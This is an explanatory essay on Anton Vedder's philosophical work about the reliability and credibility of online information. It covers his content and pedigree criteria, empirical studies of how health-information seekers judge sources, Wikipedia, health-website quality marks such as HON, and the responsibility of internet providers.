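# Anton Vedder on the reliability and credibility of online information

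## How Vedder distinguishes reliability from credibility

Anton Vedder is a philosopher who has written since about 2001 on how people decide whether to believe what they find online. He worked in the law faculty of Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Since July 2014, according to researchportal.be's page *Anton Vedder*, he has belonged to the Centre for IT & IP Law at KU Leuven in Belgium, where he has worked on topics including health data, the security of medical devices and algorithmic decision-making. His best-known text on online information is a five-page paper he wrote in 2003 with Robert Wachbroit, a philosopher at the University of Maryland.

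Vedder uses "reliability" for how well justified a piece of information is, and "credibility" for how far people are prepared to believe the person or organisation behind it. Most readers cannot check the information, so they look at the source instead. Vedder writes about how that substitution works and how the internet affects it.

Vedder's papers on the subject came out over about eight years. In *Misinformation Through the Internet*, Vedder (2001) gave a first version of the argument, using the terms "primary" and "secondary epistemic criteria". A joint research project of Tilburg and Maryland followed this up in the spring and early summer of 2002 with in-depth interviews, funded by the Netherlands Organization for Scientific Research. Vedder explains in *What people think about the reliability of medical information on the Internet* that the subjects were Dutch patients and consumers,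 physicians and providers of online content. Vedder and Wachbroit (2003) then introduced the terms "content criteria" and "pedigree criteria" in *Reliability of information on the Internet*. Given where the two men worked, that paper probably came out of the same collaboration, although Tilburg's catalogue dates it to 2004 and lists it with a different project that Vedder led, on globalization and how the law handles ethical questions.

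Vedder (2005), in *Expert knowledge for non‐experts*, looked at lay people who read what experts wrote for one another. Vedder and Lenstra (2006) followed with a four-page article, *Reliability and security of information*. Vedder and Custers (2009) gave the plainest definitions in the series in *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?*, a chapter about ultrafast optical networks. They needed the definitions for a few paragraphs on how faster networks might affect the quality of information.

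### What counts as information, and why its reliability is a moral matter

Vedder uses "information" narrowly, to mean material that someone offers for public distribution and on which people can base decisions about actions or policies. This excludes music and film footage, because their makers intend them mainly as art or entertainment. It also excludes e-mail and the data behind online purchases. For the 2002 interviews, Vedder narrowed the definition further to medical information in databases on websites open to the general public, leaving out newsgroups, mailing lists and online consultations with doctors.

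This definition does not require the material to be true. A false statement about a disease counts as information if someone publishes it and a patient could act on it. Vedder needs the definition to include false statements because his subject is misinformation.

Vedder's moral argument also depends on the link to decisions. In his examples, one person reads pseudoscientific claims on a quasi-medical site and turns down recognised therapy for a serious disease, another underestimates the risks of some behaviour, and a third studies from wrong material and hinders their own search for truth. Other people can suffer too. Lies hamper a search for truth that many think benefits society as a whole, and people can use the internet to feed old prejudices or start new ones. Vedder grants that misinformation sometimes has trivial effects. Its moral importance therefore depends mostly on what is at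 stake in the decision, and an error in a table of football results hardly matters.

Vedder also expects the objection that none of this is new. He grants that similar problems have existed since the first mass media, but replies that they now occur on a much larger scale and that no moral law forbids thinking about an old problem. He also sees a difference from earlier media in that readers have trouble applying their usual tests of a source to what they find online.

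### Content criteria and pedigree criteria

In the abstract of their paper, Vedder and Wachbroit argue for distinguishing content criteria of reliability from pedigree criteria, and the reliability of information from its accessibility and usability. They then turn to common failures to recognise reliability or unreliability. The paper's main distinction is between the two kinds of criteria for reliability. Credibility comes in through the pedigree criteria, but the word does not occur in the abstract, and it would be a mistake to report the paper as being about reliability versus credibility.

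Vedder and Custers define reliability, in the normative sense that interests them, as "a matter of proper justification" in terms of both kinds of criteria. Content criteria are conditions of reliability that depend on the content of the information. They include logical criteria and criteria of evidence. Mostly only experts can apply criteria of evidence, meaning people who know the subject or have the relevant training or experience. Vedder and Custers say that content criteria "arguably" also include "subject-matter criteria", but they don't explain the term. They may mean the standards peculiar to a field, such as what a pharmacist expects any statement of a dose to include.

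Pedigree criteria concern the authority of the source or intermediary and its established legitimacy and credibility. An intermediary, such as a librarian or specialised publisher, selects an author's material or passes it on to readers. Vedder and Custers hold that credibility-conferring institutions establish these criteria. They use "institution" broadly, for anything from a well-organised institute to a complicated network of cultural and social arrangements.

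In the 2001 chapter, Vedder describes authority, trustworthiness and credibility as "assigned" to the people or organisations behind the information. People seem to assign them on the basis of a track record, a reputation or someone else's guarantee. He finds that these judgements rest in turn on procedures for recognising people and organisations, some explicit and some not, and on traditions of reputation and habit. A reader might find out that an author works at a university, then ask what kind of university it is and whether people there follow accepted methods. The reader might also notice where the text appeared, for instance in a respected journal or a university library.

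Credibility, unlike evidence, depends on other people. If everyone stopped recognising a university, its researchers would lose credibility at once, but the data in their published papers would not change. Vedder's own usage is looser. In 2001 he also writes of the "perceived reliability" of sources, applying the word to both information and its providers. Using "reliability" only for information and "credibility" only for sources is stricter than his wording, but it fits how he uses the ideas.

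### From four groups of criteria to two kinds

Vedder's primary criteria of 2001 covered more than the later content criteria. He took them from L. Berti and D. Graveleau, who presented a paper on designing and filtering online information quality at a conference in Rotterdam in 1998. Berti and Graveleau sorted the criteria into four groups, all of which Vedder called "primary criteria of reliability". The right-hand column below is a reconstruction of where each criterion would go under the later distinctions.

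| Group in 2001 | Examples Vedder gives | Nearest place in the later scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic quality | consistency, coherence, accuracy, accordance with observations | content criteria |
| Contextual quality | completeness, accordance with the latest observations | content criteria |
| Management and presentation | interpretability, accessibility, security | usability; accessibility; security as a topic of its own |
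| Relative quality | applicability for the user, relation to comparable sets of information | usability, for applicability; no obvious place for the comparison |

The 2001 list included accessibility and applicability for the user among the criteria of reliability. Two years later, Vedder and Wachbroit argued that accessibility and usability are separate from reliability, a change of position that removes roughly half of the old list. Security also seems no longer to be a criterion, since Vedder and Lenstra name it beside reliability in their title, and Vedder and Custers discuss the security of transactions alongside the reliability of information.

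In a short, undated version of the 2001 argument, Vedder gives only consistency, coherence, accuracy and accordance with observations as examples of primary criteria. He leaves out access and the user, perhaps because he was changing his mind or perhaps just to save space.

The status of the source-based tests also changed. In 2001 Vedder introduced them as "secondary criteria", which most people fall back on because they lack the expertise to apply the primary ones. By 2009 Vedder and Custers call them "pedigree criteria" and stress that experts use them too. The new names also drop the suggestion that these tests are second best.

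### A patient looks up a dose

In an invented example of how the criteria apply, a patient has lost the leaflet for a box of 500 mg tablets and finds a web page about the drug. The page gives the adult dose as two tablets every eight hours, with a maximum of 3 grams in 24 hours.

The patient can apply one content criterion, consistency, without expert knowledge. Two tablets make 1 gram, so three doses a day make 3 grams, which agrees with the stated limit. If the author had written "every four hours", the total would have been 6 grams, twice the limit, and anyone who could multiply would have known that something was wrong. But consistency is a weak test, because a page with a dangerous dose and an equally dangerous limit would pass it. Judging whether 3 grams is the right limit requires evidence from trials and records of side effects, which the patient has probably never seen and could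 not assess.

So the patient looks at the source. A named pharmacist has signed the page, and the site belongs to a university hospital. The name and the hospital's logo are indicators, visible signs from which a reader infers reliability. These indicators have value only because of arrangements the patient knows little about: an authority registers pharmacists, the hospital has a reputation to lose, and people are used to taking its advice. A family doctor who opened the same page would quite likely also check who had recommended the dose before, or instead of, rereading the trials.

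Now suppose the hospital moves the page behind a staff login, so the patient can no longer read it. The page is still as reliable as before, because the trials and the pharmacist are the same and the dose is just as well justified.

A pharmacist might rewrite a public web page about a drug for colleagues, giving the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight and a lower dose for patients whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below a certain level. This improves the page for a nephrologist. A patient can still open it but can't tell how many tablets to take, so for the patient it is reliable but unusable. Vedder took up a similar problem in 2005. The internet gives everyone access to expert knowledge, but non-experts easily misunderstand material that nobody has adapted for them, sometimes with bad results when they act on it. Even if usability is treated as separate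 from reliability, a patient who misreads a correct dose can end up as ill as one who follows a wrong dose.

The reverse case gives the best reason to separate them. Suppose a stranger puts up a free page, in large type and simple words, with a limit of 6 grams that the stranger made up. This page meets two "criteria of reliability" on the 2001 list, accessibility and applicability, that the hospital's correct page fails. Vedder never proposed adding up marks, but a list on which an invented dose can meet any criteria of reliability in this way mixes two questions together. The problems also need different fixes. A page behind a login needs wider access and a technical text needs plainer wording, while an invented dose has to be corrected or taken down.

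The separation is less clean when information fits some people and not others. If the patient is a child of eight, the adult dose could be called unreliable, or reliable but unusable. In the conclusion of the 2001 chapter, Vedder mentions that requirements of reliability may differ with contexts and purposes, which is a reason to take the user into account. Still, it seems better to look at exactly what the page states. "Adults may take up to 3 grams a day" is as well justified when a child reads it as when an adult does, but it gives no dose for the child. If the author had left out the word "adults", the content would be at fault, because the sentence would go beyond what the trials support. Completeness, from the old second group, therefore has to stay among the content criteria, and many complaints that a page "does not apply to me" will turn out to be about missing conditions.

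Accuracy is harder to place than the table suggests. The pharmacist might have drawn the 3-gram limit from the best trials of the day, and a larger trial might later show harm above 2 grams. Under the 2001 list, the page would always have failed on accuracy. Vedder and Custers treat reliability as proper justification, so on their account the page would have been reliable when the pharmacist wrote it and stopped being so once the new trial came out. Their account is more useful to readers, who can ask for good grounds but have no separate way to look up the truth, although it means that reliable information can be false.

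### Does a good pedigree make information reliable?

Vedder does not settle whether a good pedigree is part of what makes information reliable or only evidence that the information is reliable.

Vedder's wording in 2001 mostly suggests that secondary criteria are evidence of reliability. He writes that they concern the perceived reliability of the sources "rather than the information itself". He says people look for "traces" of reliability and gather "indications" about the source's background, and he asks for "indicators of reliability" that readers can see online.

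The 2009 wording suggests instead that pedigree is part of what makes information reliable. Vedder and Custers make reliability a matter of proper justification in terms of both content criteria and pedigree criteria, and they call both "conditions or criteria of reliability". A condition of something is ordinarily required for it to hold. Read strictly, then, information about a dose would not be fully reliable without a good pedigree, however strong the trials supporting it.

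The strict reading has some merit. The hospital's page gives a number and no evidence. Without a competent pharmacist behind it, it is hard to see what would justify the number, as it appears there, to anyone. If a stranger guessed the same 3 grams and published a page with identical wording, most people would still call the hospital's page reliable and the stranger's lucky, even though the pages differ only in where they came from.

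But the guess shows less than it seems to, because the stranger has seen none of the evidence. A pharmacist whose registration had lapsed, and whom no institution still recognised, could work through the same trials and arrive at an equally well justified dose. So the author's actual competence and care matter to the justification, while pedigree criteria, as Vedder and Custers define them, concern authority and *established* credibility, meaning recognition by others. Recognition is good evidence because it usually goes with competence, but a famous hospital can still misprint a dose. On the strict reading, the misprint would be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another, which is an odd thing to tell a patient. If pedigree is instead treated as evidence of reliability, the dose is simply unreliable and the hospital's name is misleading.

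One of Vedder's own examples supports the same conclusion. Among the ways of misleading people, he lists making correct information appear to come from a suspicious source. He treats the information as still correct and its presentation as manipulated. A defender of the strict reading could fairly reply that the trick hides the true pedigree without changing it. But then what readers see online is at best a sign of the pedigree, so they still have to rely on evidence.

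The two wordings can be partly reconciled, because "justification" can mean either the grounds for the dose, which lie in the trials, or a particular reader's grounds for accepting it. The patient's grounds for accepting the dose are almost entirely the pharmacist's standing, so in that sense pedigree does belong to proper justification. Vedder and Custers do not say which sense they intend. They do report, from earlier research, that many problems with online reliability arise because receivers misperceive reliability or fail to perceive it, not because the information lacks it. That finding makes most sense if a page's reliability is distinct from the signs by which a reader judges it.

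## Why readers misjudge online sources

Most readers, like the patient who looked up a dose, have trouble applying content criteria, and this was already true of print long before the internet. In Vedder's view, with online information they began to have trouble with pedigree criteria as well.

### Missing, false and unreadable signs

In 2001 Vedder pointed out that the author of a web page is often anonymous or has only a virtual identity. If "drmark71" recommends a treatment, a reader can't find out whether Mark is a doctor or where he trained. Online texts also often lack the traditional intermediaries. A reader who has never heard of a medical book's author can still rely on the judgement of the specialised publisher that accepted the book and the librarian who chose it. Anyone can put the same text on a website without the approval of either. Vedder adds that automated systems play a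 growing part in providing information, a point more relevant to AI systems than to ordinary web pages.

The signs readers rely on can also be false. Vedder and Custers expected that growing networks would give people more chances to pose as someone else, and they cite phishing as an example. A criminal sends an e-mail that copies a bank's messages exactly and asks for the customer's password. The customer may check the logo, the wording and the signature and find nothing wrong.

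Because the internet is global, a genuine sign of reliability can also mean nothing to the reader. Suppose a Dutch patient finds a page by a member of a medical college in Peru. The doctor may be excellent, but the patient doesn't know how the college admits members or whether it ever expels any. Vedder notes that recognition procedures and traditions of reputation differ between cultures, and that a reader who understands a foreign procedure might still reject it. For example, a patient could learn how a school of traditional healers certifies its graduates and yet give the certificate no weight.

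The missing signs of reliability explain why readers would be unsure, but not why they would be wrong. Someone who noticed that a page had no author could decline to believe it. To explain the mistakes, Vedder has to assume that readers carry on as if the signs were there. Vedder and Custers come close to saying this when they write that people's ways of assessing reliability are still largely geared to traditional media. A reader used to books may assume that somebody has checked a neatly laid-out page. *Unreliable information on the internet* (2006), a law paper, similarly says that the traditional structures for assessing reliability were lacking or worked badly online, and that clear social norms had not yet developed.

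### Trusting too much and trusting too little

In 2009, Vedder and Custers blamed many problems on readers who misperceive reliability or don't perceive it at all. They wrote of "(un-) reliability", so they meant both taking unreliable information for reliable and taking reliable information for unreliable. The table below follows from what Vedder and his co-authors say, but it is not his own.

| | The reader trusts it | The reader distrusts it |
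|---|---|---|
| **Reliable information** | Correct: a patient follows the right dose on a hospital's page | Mistake: a patient dismisses a sound page because of the advertisements around it |
| **Unreliable information** | Mistake: a customer answers an e-mail that imitates the bank | Correct: a customer phones the bank and deletes the e-mail |

The case of the advertisements has a real counterpart. In focus groups that Eysenbach and Köhler held in Germany for *How do consumers search for and appraise health information*, one participant described an AIDS site that was "not too bad actually" but carried banners for pornographic websites. The banners badly damaged the site's credibility for that participant, though they had no bearing on whether the medical advice was right.

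People can make both mistakes at once. Fuhrer et al. (2021), in *Pseudoexpertise*, discuss the worry that some people ignore real experts while non-experts pose as experts and take their place. The more recent *Identifying fake experts* proposes a framework for spotting illegitimate expertise with indicators based on content and on actors, similar to Vedder's division between content and pedigree.

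The 2009 claim that such problems are "not problems of information lacking reliability" fits undeserved distrust best, because then nothing is wrong with the information. It is too strong for phishing. The customer misperceives the e-mail, but the e-mail is also a fraud, and the harm would disappear if either the misperception or the fraud were removed.

A reader who accepts only pages signed by someone at a familiar institution will believe fewer quacks but will also reject the Peruvian doctor. General suspicion mostly replaces one mistake with the other. To reduce both, readers need signs that distinguish good pages from bad ones.

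A reader can also judge a source correctly by luck. Another person in the German groups thought that a picture of "a honestly smiling man" on a site would be very important. If the man's advice happens to be sound, this reader trusts reliable information, but would trust a dishonest man with a similar picture just as readily.

### When the reader trusts the right page and misreads it

In 2005, Vedder described a risk that does not fit in the table. Non-experts can misunderstand sound information that experts wrote for one another. Suppose a cardiology journal correctly reports that a drug halves the risk of a complication. A cardiologist sees from the figures that the risk fell from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. A patient who takes in only the word "halves" may press for the drug and put up with its side effects to lower the risk by 1 in 1,000. That may be a bad decision, even though the patient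 was right to trust the journal.

Vedder and Custers say that the absence of intermediaries becomes more of a problem as texts meant for experts reach a wider public. A good medical publisher vouches for a text and also has it rewritten for the people who will buy it. Clearer signs of pedigree would not help a patient understand a cardiology paper, and might even make the patient surer of a wrong reading.

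### What people do when they search

Vedder meant to test his account with the Dutch interviews of 2002. He planned to cover how people compared the internet with other media, how they assessed what they found there, and whether unreliable information had harmed them. He included general practitioners to learn how patients' online reading affected their relationship with the doctor, and content providers to learn whether they were aware of the problem. His announcement lists these questions but not the answers. Vedder and Custers may have had the interviews in mind when they appealed to "earlier research" in 2009, but they don't name the research, so their claim needs support from other people's work.

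Eysenbach and Köhler's 2002 BMJ study is the most useful because it compared what people said with what they did. The researchers held focus groups with 21 people in Heidelberg. Six months later they watched 17 people, six of them from those groups, search the web in a laboratory. Each person got eight or nine health questions, such as whether a traveller to Australia needs malaria tablets, and had up to 20 minutes for each. In the focus groups, people said they looked primarily at the source, a professional design, a scientific or official touch, the language and ease of use. In the laboratory, nobody tried to find out who ran a site. Afterwards the researchers went back over the answers with 12 participants, who could name the site or the organisation behind it for only 18 of 86 answers.

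The participants' statements support Vedder, but their behavior fits his 2001 account rather badly. The researchers report that whenever participants failed to name a site's origin, the site had disclosed it and they had paid no attention, so missing pedigree can't have been the obstacle. The result fits the 2009 wording better, since "not perceiving" covers a reader who never looks.

Eysenbach and Köhler warn that the participants in their study had nothing at stake. Someone with a frightening diagnosis might check more carefully. Forgetting a site's name is also weak evidence that a participant never glanced at the name.

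Eysenbach and Köhler add that they came across no gross misinformation, though they did not set out to grade the answers, and that wrong answers more probably came from misunderstanding. Misunderstanding a page is different from misjudging how reliable it is, so this is better evidence for Vedder's 2005 warning than for the 2009 claim. In six cases, people looking for the law on abortion ended up on Austrian or Swiss sites, and only half of them noticed. Those pages may have been reliable about Austria or Switzerland, but they did not necessarily apply in Germany.

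Dutch patients looked at sources more than the people in Heidelberg seemed to. *Under Construction* (Adams, 2006) describes a study by Adams, de Bont and Berg of 18 people who had already used the internet for health questions. The researchers visited them at home or at work, asked them to repeat their last health search and then gave them some standard questions. These people considered the source while reading the list of search results, before they clicked, so a researcher who waited for them to open an "about us" page would have missed it. One man looking for news of a virus checked the dates, then settled on a page from a county health department. He said he chose it because it agreed with what he had just read elsewhere and because a public health department was probably fairly reliable.

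A woman in the same study tested a health site by looking at its page on shingles, which her husband had had. She found the page quite good but wanted more detail. She was testing the site's content despite having no medical training. This doesn't refute Vedder, who wrote only that people are *often* unable to apply such tests, but he overlooks her method, which was to judge the whole site by the one subject she knew. The method is sensible but risky, because a site that is right about shingles can still be wrong about other diseases.

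Adams concludes more broadly that patients build up reliability as they piece together an answer from several sites, and that it is not a fixed property of a piece of information. In Vedder's terms, this describes how people become confident in an answer, not whether it is properly justified. Adams deliberately avoided judging how well people searched, so the study can't show how often their answers were correct.

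For *Communicating Authority Online*, Lackaff and Cheong (2008) held five focus groups with 42 students and surveyed 272, all from an introductory communication course in the United States. In the focus groups, students found a page more credible if it named any author, which is a poor indicator because anyone can type a name. Only one student mentioned the author's authority. Yet 197 of the 272 students surveyed said that expert credentials would make them more likely to use a page. The students seem to have valued credentials when a researcher reminded them but seldom thought of them otherwise.

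Several students also misread a visible sign, the web address. They believed that only non-profit organisations could use addresses ending in ".org" or ".net", and expected better information there. People can therefore misread an indicator even in the country where it is most familiar, which makes Vedder's point about foreign institutions look too narrow.

Earlier studies that Lackaff and Cheong cite found little correlation between a page's accuracy and the usual cues, such as the author's credentials or the date of the last update. This finding is more awkward for Vedder, because if it is right, a reader could check every cue carefully and still misjudge the page. This would not make pedigree worthless, since these cues are crude and a credential on a screen is only a sign of an institution's recognition. But it does weaken the idea that readers would do much better if they could see more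 of these cues.

All of these groups are small or unrepresentative. Seven of the studies listed in a systematic review, *Consumer Evaluation of the Quality of Online Health Information*, had 13 to 46 participants each. The searches also date from the 2000s, when people typically started from a page of links.

### Can agreement between sources replace authority?

R. David Lankes, an information scientist, thinks that people online are replacing an "authority" approach to credibility with a "reliability" approach (*Trusting the Internet*, 2007). In the first, they let a trusted source decide for them. In the second, they compare many sources and look for what these have in common. Lankes uses "reliability" to mean consistency, as when a car starts every morning, whereas Vedder uses it to mean proper justification, so "cross-checking" is a less confusing name for the second approach here. A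 viewer who believes one newsreader is relying on authority, while a viewer who switches between stations to see whether they report the same thing is cross-checking.

If Lankes is right that readers now cross-check information instead of relying on its pedigree, Vedder worries too much about missing pedigree. The man with the virus pages was cross-checking, and so were many of the American students. However, *Credibility on the internet* (Lankes, 2008) makes only a conceptual argument for this shift and includes no study of users that would show how common it is.

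Cross-checking also depends on pedigree more than it appears to. Take a yes-or-no question and three websites that each get such questions right seven times out of ten. If they work independently and all three agree, the answer is right about 93% of the time, because the chance that all three are right is 0.343 and the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.027. If two of them copied the third, their agreement adds nothing and the figure stays at 70%. The reader sees the same three pages in both cases and has to find out where each site got its information to tell the difference, which is again a question of pedigree. Lankes himself mentions "astroturfing", where marketing firms set up sites that look like the work of ordinary citizens. A firm with ten such sites can make them all agree, and readers may mistake them for ten independent sources.

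Lankes thinks people can still become authorities by being right again and again, and that they lose that standing when they start getting things wrong. His example is New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when residents used chat rooms and local websites to sort out false and contradictory reports from the government and the mass media. Those who gave the most consistently accurate information became authorities. Vedder had also counted a person's history among the grounds for credibility. But a track record can form only if people find out whether the information was right. Residents could soon find out whether a particular street was under water, but a patient who takes a slightly wrong dose for years may never discover the error.

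Lankes also identifies a cause of misjudgement that Vedder leaves out. When a school blocks a website, the student's browser may show "site not found", the same message that follows a mistyped address. The student may well conclude that the site is defunct or badly run. Neither the student nor the site's owner controls the software that causes this mistake, and paying more attention to authors would not prevent it.

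### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is the hardest case for Vedder's explanation. Volunteers write it, mostly under pseudonyms or anonymously, and almost anyone can change almost any article. By the standards of 2001, it has nearly every feature that should leave readers without clues to its reliability, yet it became one of the most popular sites on the web.

The philosopher Don Fallis, whose work Lackaff and Cheong summarise, treats judging information as a case of judging testimony. David Hume approached reports of miracles in the same way, asking how likely the event was and how far one could trust the person reporting it. A Wikipedia reader can tell little about the person who wrote a statement, so must judge it by how likely it is and whether anyone else confirms it.

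Lackaff and Cheong suggest that readers may trust the process instead, and call this "authority from below". Vedder could accept that, since he counts any network of social arrangements as a possible credibility-conferring institution, and a community of volunteers who correct each other's errors would qualify. But if every arrangement that leads people to trust a text counts as an institution, hardly any case could show that people trust texts without relying on pedigree.

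Most of the students can't have been trusting Wikipedia's editing process, because they didn't know what it was. In the survey, 151 of 272 said they were very familiar with Wikipedia and understood well how it worked, but only 10 knew how to edit an article and 2 had done it. One student in the focus groups had vandalised an article as a joke and was surprised to see someone remove the change within minutes. The other focus group students showed no knowledge of any such quality control, and eight were openly sceptical of open editing.

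Older authorities still influenced the students. One professor had threatened to fail any student who used Wikipedia, and several others had warned against it. When students did judge an article, many looked for citations and links, relying on the pedigree of those sources because they didn't know the author's. That supports Vedder, although a long list of references proves little unless someone reads them.

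Many students also used Wikipedia only for things that hardly mattered, such as a band's list of albums. One used it without trusting it, saying that they did not know how much of it was "legit", but that it was there and it was easy. This is reasonable when little depends on the answer, and Vedder has no reason to object, since he ties the moral importance of misinformation to what is at stake.

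## What Vedder proposes and whom he holds responsible

In 2001 Vedder proposed two strategies against online misinformation, meant to support each other. One is to teach readers a critical attitude. The other is to make pedigree criteria usable online, so that readers who wonder who is behind a page can find out and know how to interpret the answer.

A critical reader, in Vedder's sense, keeps some distance from what is on the internet and looks for good and bad signs in the content and the source. General suspicion also leads readers to reject sound pages, so most of the benefit has to come from looking for these signs. Training might have helped the people in the Heidelberg laboratory, who paid no attention to a site's origin even when the site disclosed it, but it can't help with a page that discloses nothing. Vedder accepts that someone will have to develop new indicators for the internet,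 so teaching readers depends partly on the other strategy.

### Signs, institutions and acceptance

Making pedigree criteria usable requires three things. First, someone has to create indicators of a source's background or make existing ones easy to see. Second, institutions that confer credibility have to back those indicators, and Vedder thinks people must at least partly build these institutions anew for the internet. Third, readers have to accept the institutions, or at least be able to come to accept them.

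The pharmacist's signature on the page about a dose shows why all three are necessary. Without a register, anyone could sign as a pharmacist. A patient who had never heard of the register, or who thought it admitted anybody, would learn nothing from the signature.

Vedder suggests studying how the traditional institutions work for different kinds of information, finding out where they fail online and then repairing or replacing them. He mentions that the post office, notaries and accountants might act online as "trusted third parties", which vouch for one stranger to another. He doesn't say what they would vouch for. A notary could confirm the real name of someone posting as "drmark71", but not his medical knowledge.

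Companies were already fighting over domain names that matched their trademarks, because customers who trusted a brand in shops would also trust it online. Some Dutch public broadcasters, each with its own religious, cultural or political identity, had begun to offer free internet access. Their subscribers started from a portal of links that the broadcaster had approved. This deals with the problem of acceptance, since people choose a broadcaster they already trust. But two broadcasters could approve contradictory pages about vaccination, and the subscribers of each would feel equally well advised.

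Vedder also mentions larger systems of certification, licensing and accreditation, without working any of them out.

### The conflicts Vedder admits

A ban on anonymous publishing would give readers a name to check, but Vedder warns that it could damage privacy and free speech. A nurse, for example, may be willing to report dangerous practices at a hospital only anonymously. Teaching people to judge information for themselves can also easily turn into "paternalistic meddling". A course on how to find out who owns a website respects the reader's autonomy more than a ministry's list of sites to avoid does.

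Vedder considers moral pluralism, the variety of moral outlooks among internet users, the most serious difficulty. He argues that people will not accept a system that clashes with their deep convictions, and that a system nobody accepts does not work. He gives this practical point more weight than some people's view that every moral outlook has a right to exist and that others should tolerate it. The practical point applies even if that view is wrong.

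Vedder leaves these conflicts unresolved. He says that they are no reason to give up, that the competing norm need not win every time, and that people should weigh each proposed system's benefit against the moral loss. He does not say how much weight to give each, or work through an example. Four years later he was still asking whether one could reduce the risks of misunderstood expert information without restricting its providers or being paternalistic towards its readers.

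A voluntary system avoids some of the trouble, because an anonymous author can keep publishing without a certificate. But this also means that readers can infer very little from a missing certificate.

### Quality marks for health websites

People were already trying something like Vedder's second strategy before he described it. The Health on the Net Foundation (HON), set up in Geneva in 1995, awarded a seal to health websites that followed its code of conduct. Adams, who did fieldwork at HON in 2002 and 2003, reports that by 2002 reviewers of the field had counted at least 98 instruments for assessing online health information.

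HON's code had eight principles. A site had to state its authors' qualifications, support rather than replace the visitor's doctor, and protect visitors' privacy. It had to give sources and dates, back up its claims, provide contact details, disclose its funding and keep advertising separate from other content. Clicking the seal took a visitor to HON's information about the site. HON stated that it did not rate medical accuracy, so a site could follow the whole code and still give a wrong dose.

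The *Heidelberg Consensus Recommendations on Trustmarks* (2000) came out of a workshop on MedCERTAIN, a publicly funded European project to label health sites. The participants concluded that a mark should mainly increase trust in the provider, because medicine has no absolute truth, accuracy is very hard to check in practice and web pages keep changing. In Vedder's terms, such a mark raises a source's credibility without directly testing the reliability of its information. That helps readers only if the providers who earn the mark also tend to get their facts right, and the participants admitted that they had no evidence on whether marks did more good than harm.

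The organisations also disagreed about what "reliable" meant. Adams and de Bont compared HON with two American sites. HON looked at whether a site followed the right procedures. The government portal healthfinder linked to organisations with an established reputation and disclaimed control over what they published. Quackwatch, run by the physician Stephen Barrett, judged the content itself and rejected most alternative medicine. Healthfinder and Quackwatch both recommended the American Cancer Society's website, but Quackwatch warned that much of the site's information on alternative methods was misleading or too bland to be useful. HON recommended both healthfinder and Quackwatch, so a patient who trusted HON could get conflicting advice about the same pages.

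Adams and de Bont see these differences as an advantage, because people with different needs can choose different guides. That fits Vedder's concern about pluralism. It is less reassuring when a cancer patient picks the guide that agrees with their existing beliefs, since that choice does not change whether a treatment works.

Few patients used the marks. In the Dutch study of people searching for health information, only one participant came across a trust mark, which was a shopping guarantee. Three others saw similar logos, and nobody clicked on any of them. The participants first promised to look for such tools next time, but then said that they had no reason to trust an unfamiliar mark more than an unfamiliar site. HON had supplied an indicator and an institution but lacked acceptance among these readers, because a seal from an unknown foundation needs a pedigree of its own.

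Whether certified sites were better depends on what researchers measured. In *Readability and Quality of Online Information on Osteoarthritis*, 16 of 37 sites had HON's certificate, and these scored significantly higher on two common quality scales. *Quality of Web-based Information for the 10 Most Common Fractures* also reports a positive correlation between certification and quality. But scales like these partly measure what HON required. One of them, DISCERN, includes a question about whether a page makes its sources clear, which gave certified sites an advantage.

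*Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites* is more relevant because it scored accuracy separately. The eight certified sites averaged 16 and the other twelve averaged 13.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample (p = 0.18). The result is consistent with the seal being a good indicator of accuracy or no indicator at all.

In the osteoarthritis study, 80% of for-profit organisations had the certificate, compared with 21% of non-profit organisations and none of the professional societies, so a reader who relied on it alone would have passed over every society of specialists. Sites had to apply for the certificate, and according to *Thoracic Surgery Information on the Internet*, many good ones lacked it.

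The seal may have done more for the people who ran websites. Adams and de Bont watched HON's reviewers at work. One reviewer decided to insist on funding details from a site that called itself both not-for-profit and incorporated. The same reviewer found what looked like an advertisement for food supplements in the middle of a medical text and wanted it labelled. Corrections like these improve a page even for readers who never notice the seal. Vedder overlooks this benefit because he expects indicators to work by informing readers. The benefit also depends on someone actually checking the sites. According to *Evidence-based Patient Choice and Consumer health informatics in the Internet age*, HON had no way of enforcing its principles around 2001, but soon afterwards Adams saw its staff reviewing sites and asking for changes.

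Several of the schemes did not last. The Dutch health ministry's portal, Gezondheidskiosk, went online in 2000 and disappeared after about a year. MedCERTAIN became MedCIRCLE in 2002 and replaced its seals with labels that software could read. HON closed in December 2022. In its closing notice, which Cherian (2023) quotes in *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'*, HON said only that it could no longer maintain the site "despite all our efforts". The Heidelberg participants had worried in 2000 that nobody had a tested business model for such services.

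AMS, a menopause organisation in Australia, held HON's accreditation for 17 years and still offers its last certificate for download on its *HON Affiliation* page. It states that it continues to follow HON's principles, and it may well do so, but HON no longer checks.

Other marks are still in use. *An infodemiology study on exploring the quality and reliability of colorectal cancer* describes PIF TICK as the only British quality mark for trustworthy health information. The American seal @TRUST has eight criteria much like HON's, but *A Cross‐Sectional Study of the Quality of Online Information on Periodontal Surgery* lists a review of the medical content among them. This adds a content criterion to the certificate, but it requires the expert work that the Heidelberg group thought impractical.

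### Are internet providers responsible for what others publish?

In the chapter on misinformation, Vedder lists individual users, content providers, internet providers, governments and private organisations as parties that might be responsible, but leaves open how responsibility should be divided among them. In *Accountability of Internet Access and Service Providers*, Vedder (2001) discusses one of these groups, the companies that connect people to the internet and make other people's material available.

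Vedder first distinguishes backward-looking responsibility for what has happened from forward-looking responsibility, which means having a duty. The two are connected because it makes sense to blame someone for an act or omission only if that person had a relevant duty at the time.

Blame then has three conditions. The agent must have contributed causally to the harm, though the contribution can be indirect and the harm could have happened without it. The agent must have acted intentionally, in the weak sense of not having chosen to remain ignorant. And some moral principle must have applied to the act or its consequences, so that the agent had a duty to act differently.

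Suppose a provider hosts a page, written by someone else, that tells cancer patients to stop their treatment. The provider's computers deliver the page to readers, which is enough of a causal contribution. If a doctor complains and the provider throws the letter away unread, its ignorance is voluntary. Holding the provider responsible still requires showing that it had a duty to do something about the page.

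Vedder reverses the principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. He argues that sometimes "can implies ought". Someone who can prevent considerable harm has a duty to do so if acting would not involve significant risks, costs or burdens. The duty is stronger if nobody else can act. Authors have the first responsibility for what they publish, but if they ignore it, Vedder thinks only the providers can keep the material from spreading.

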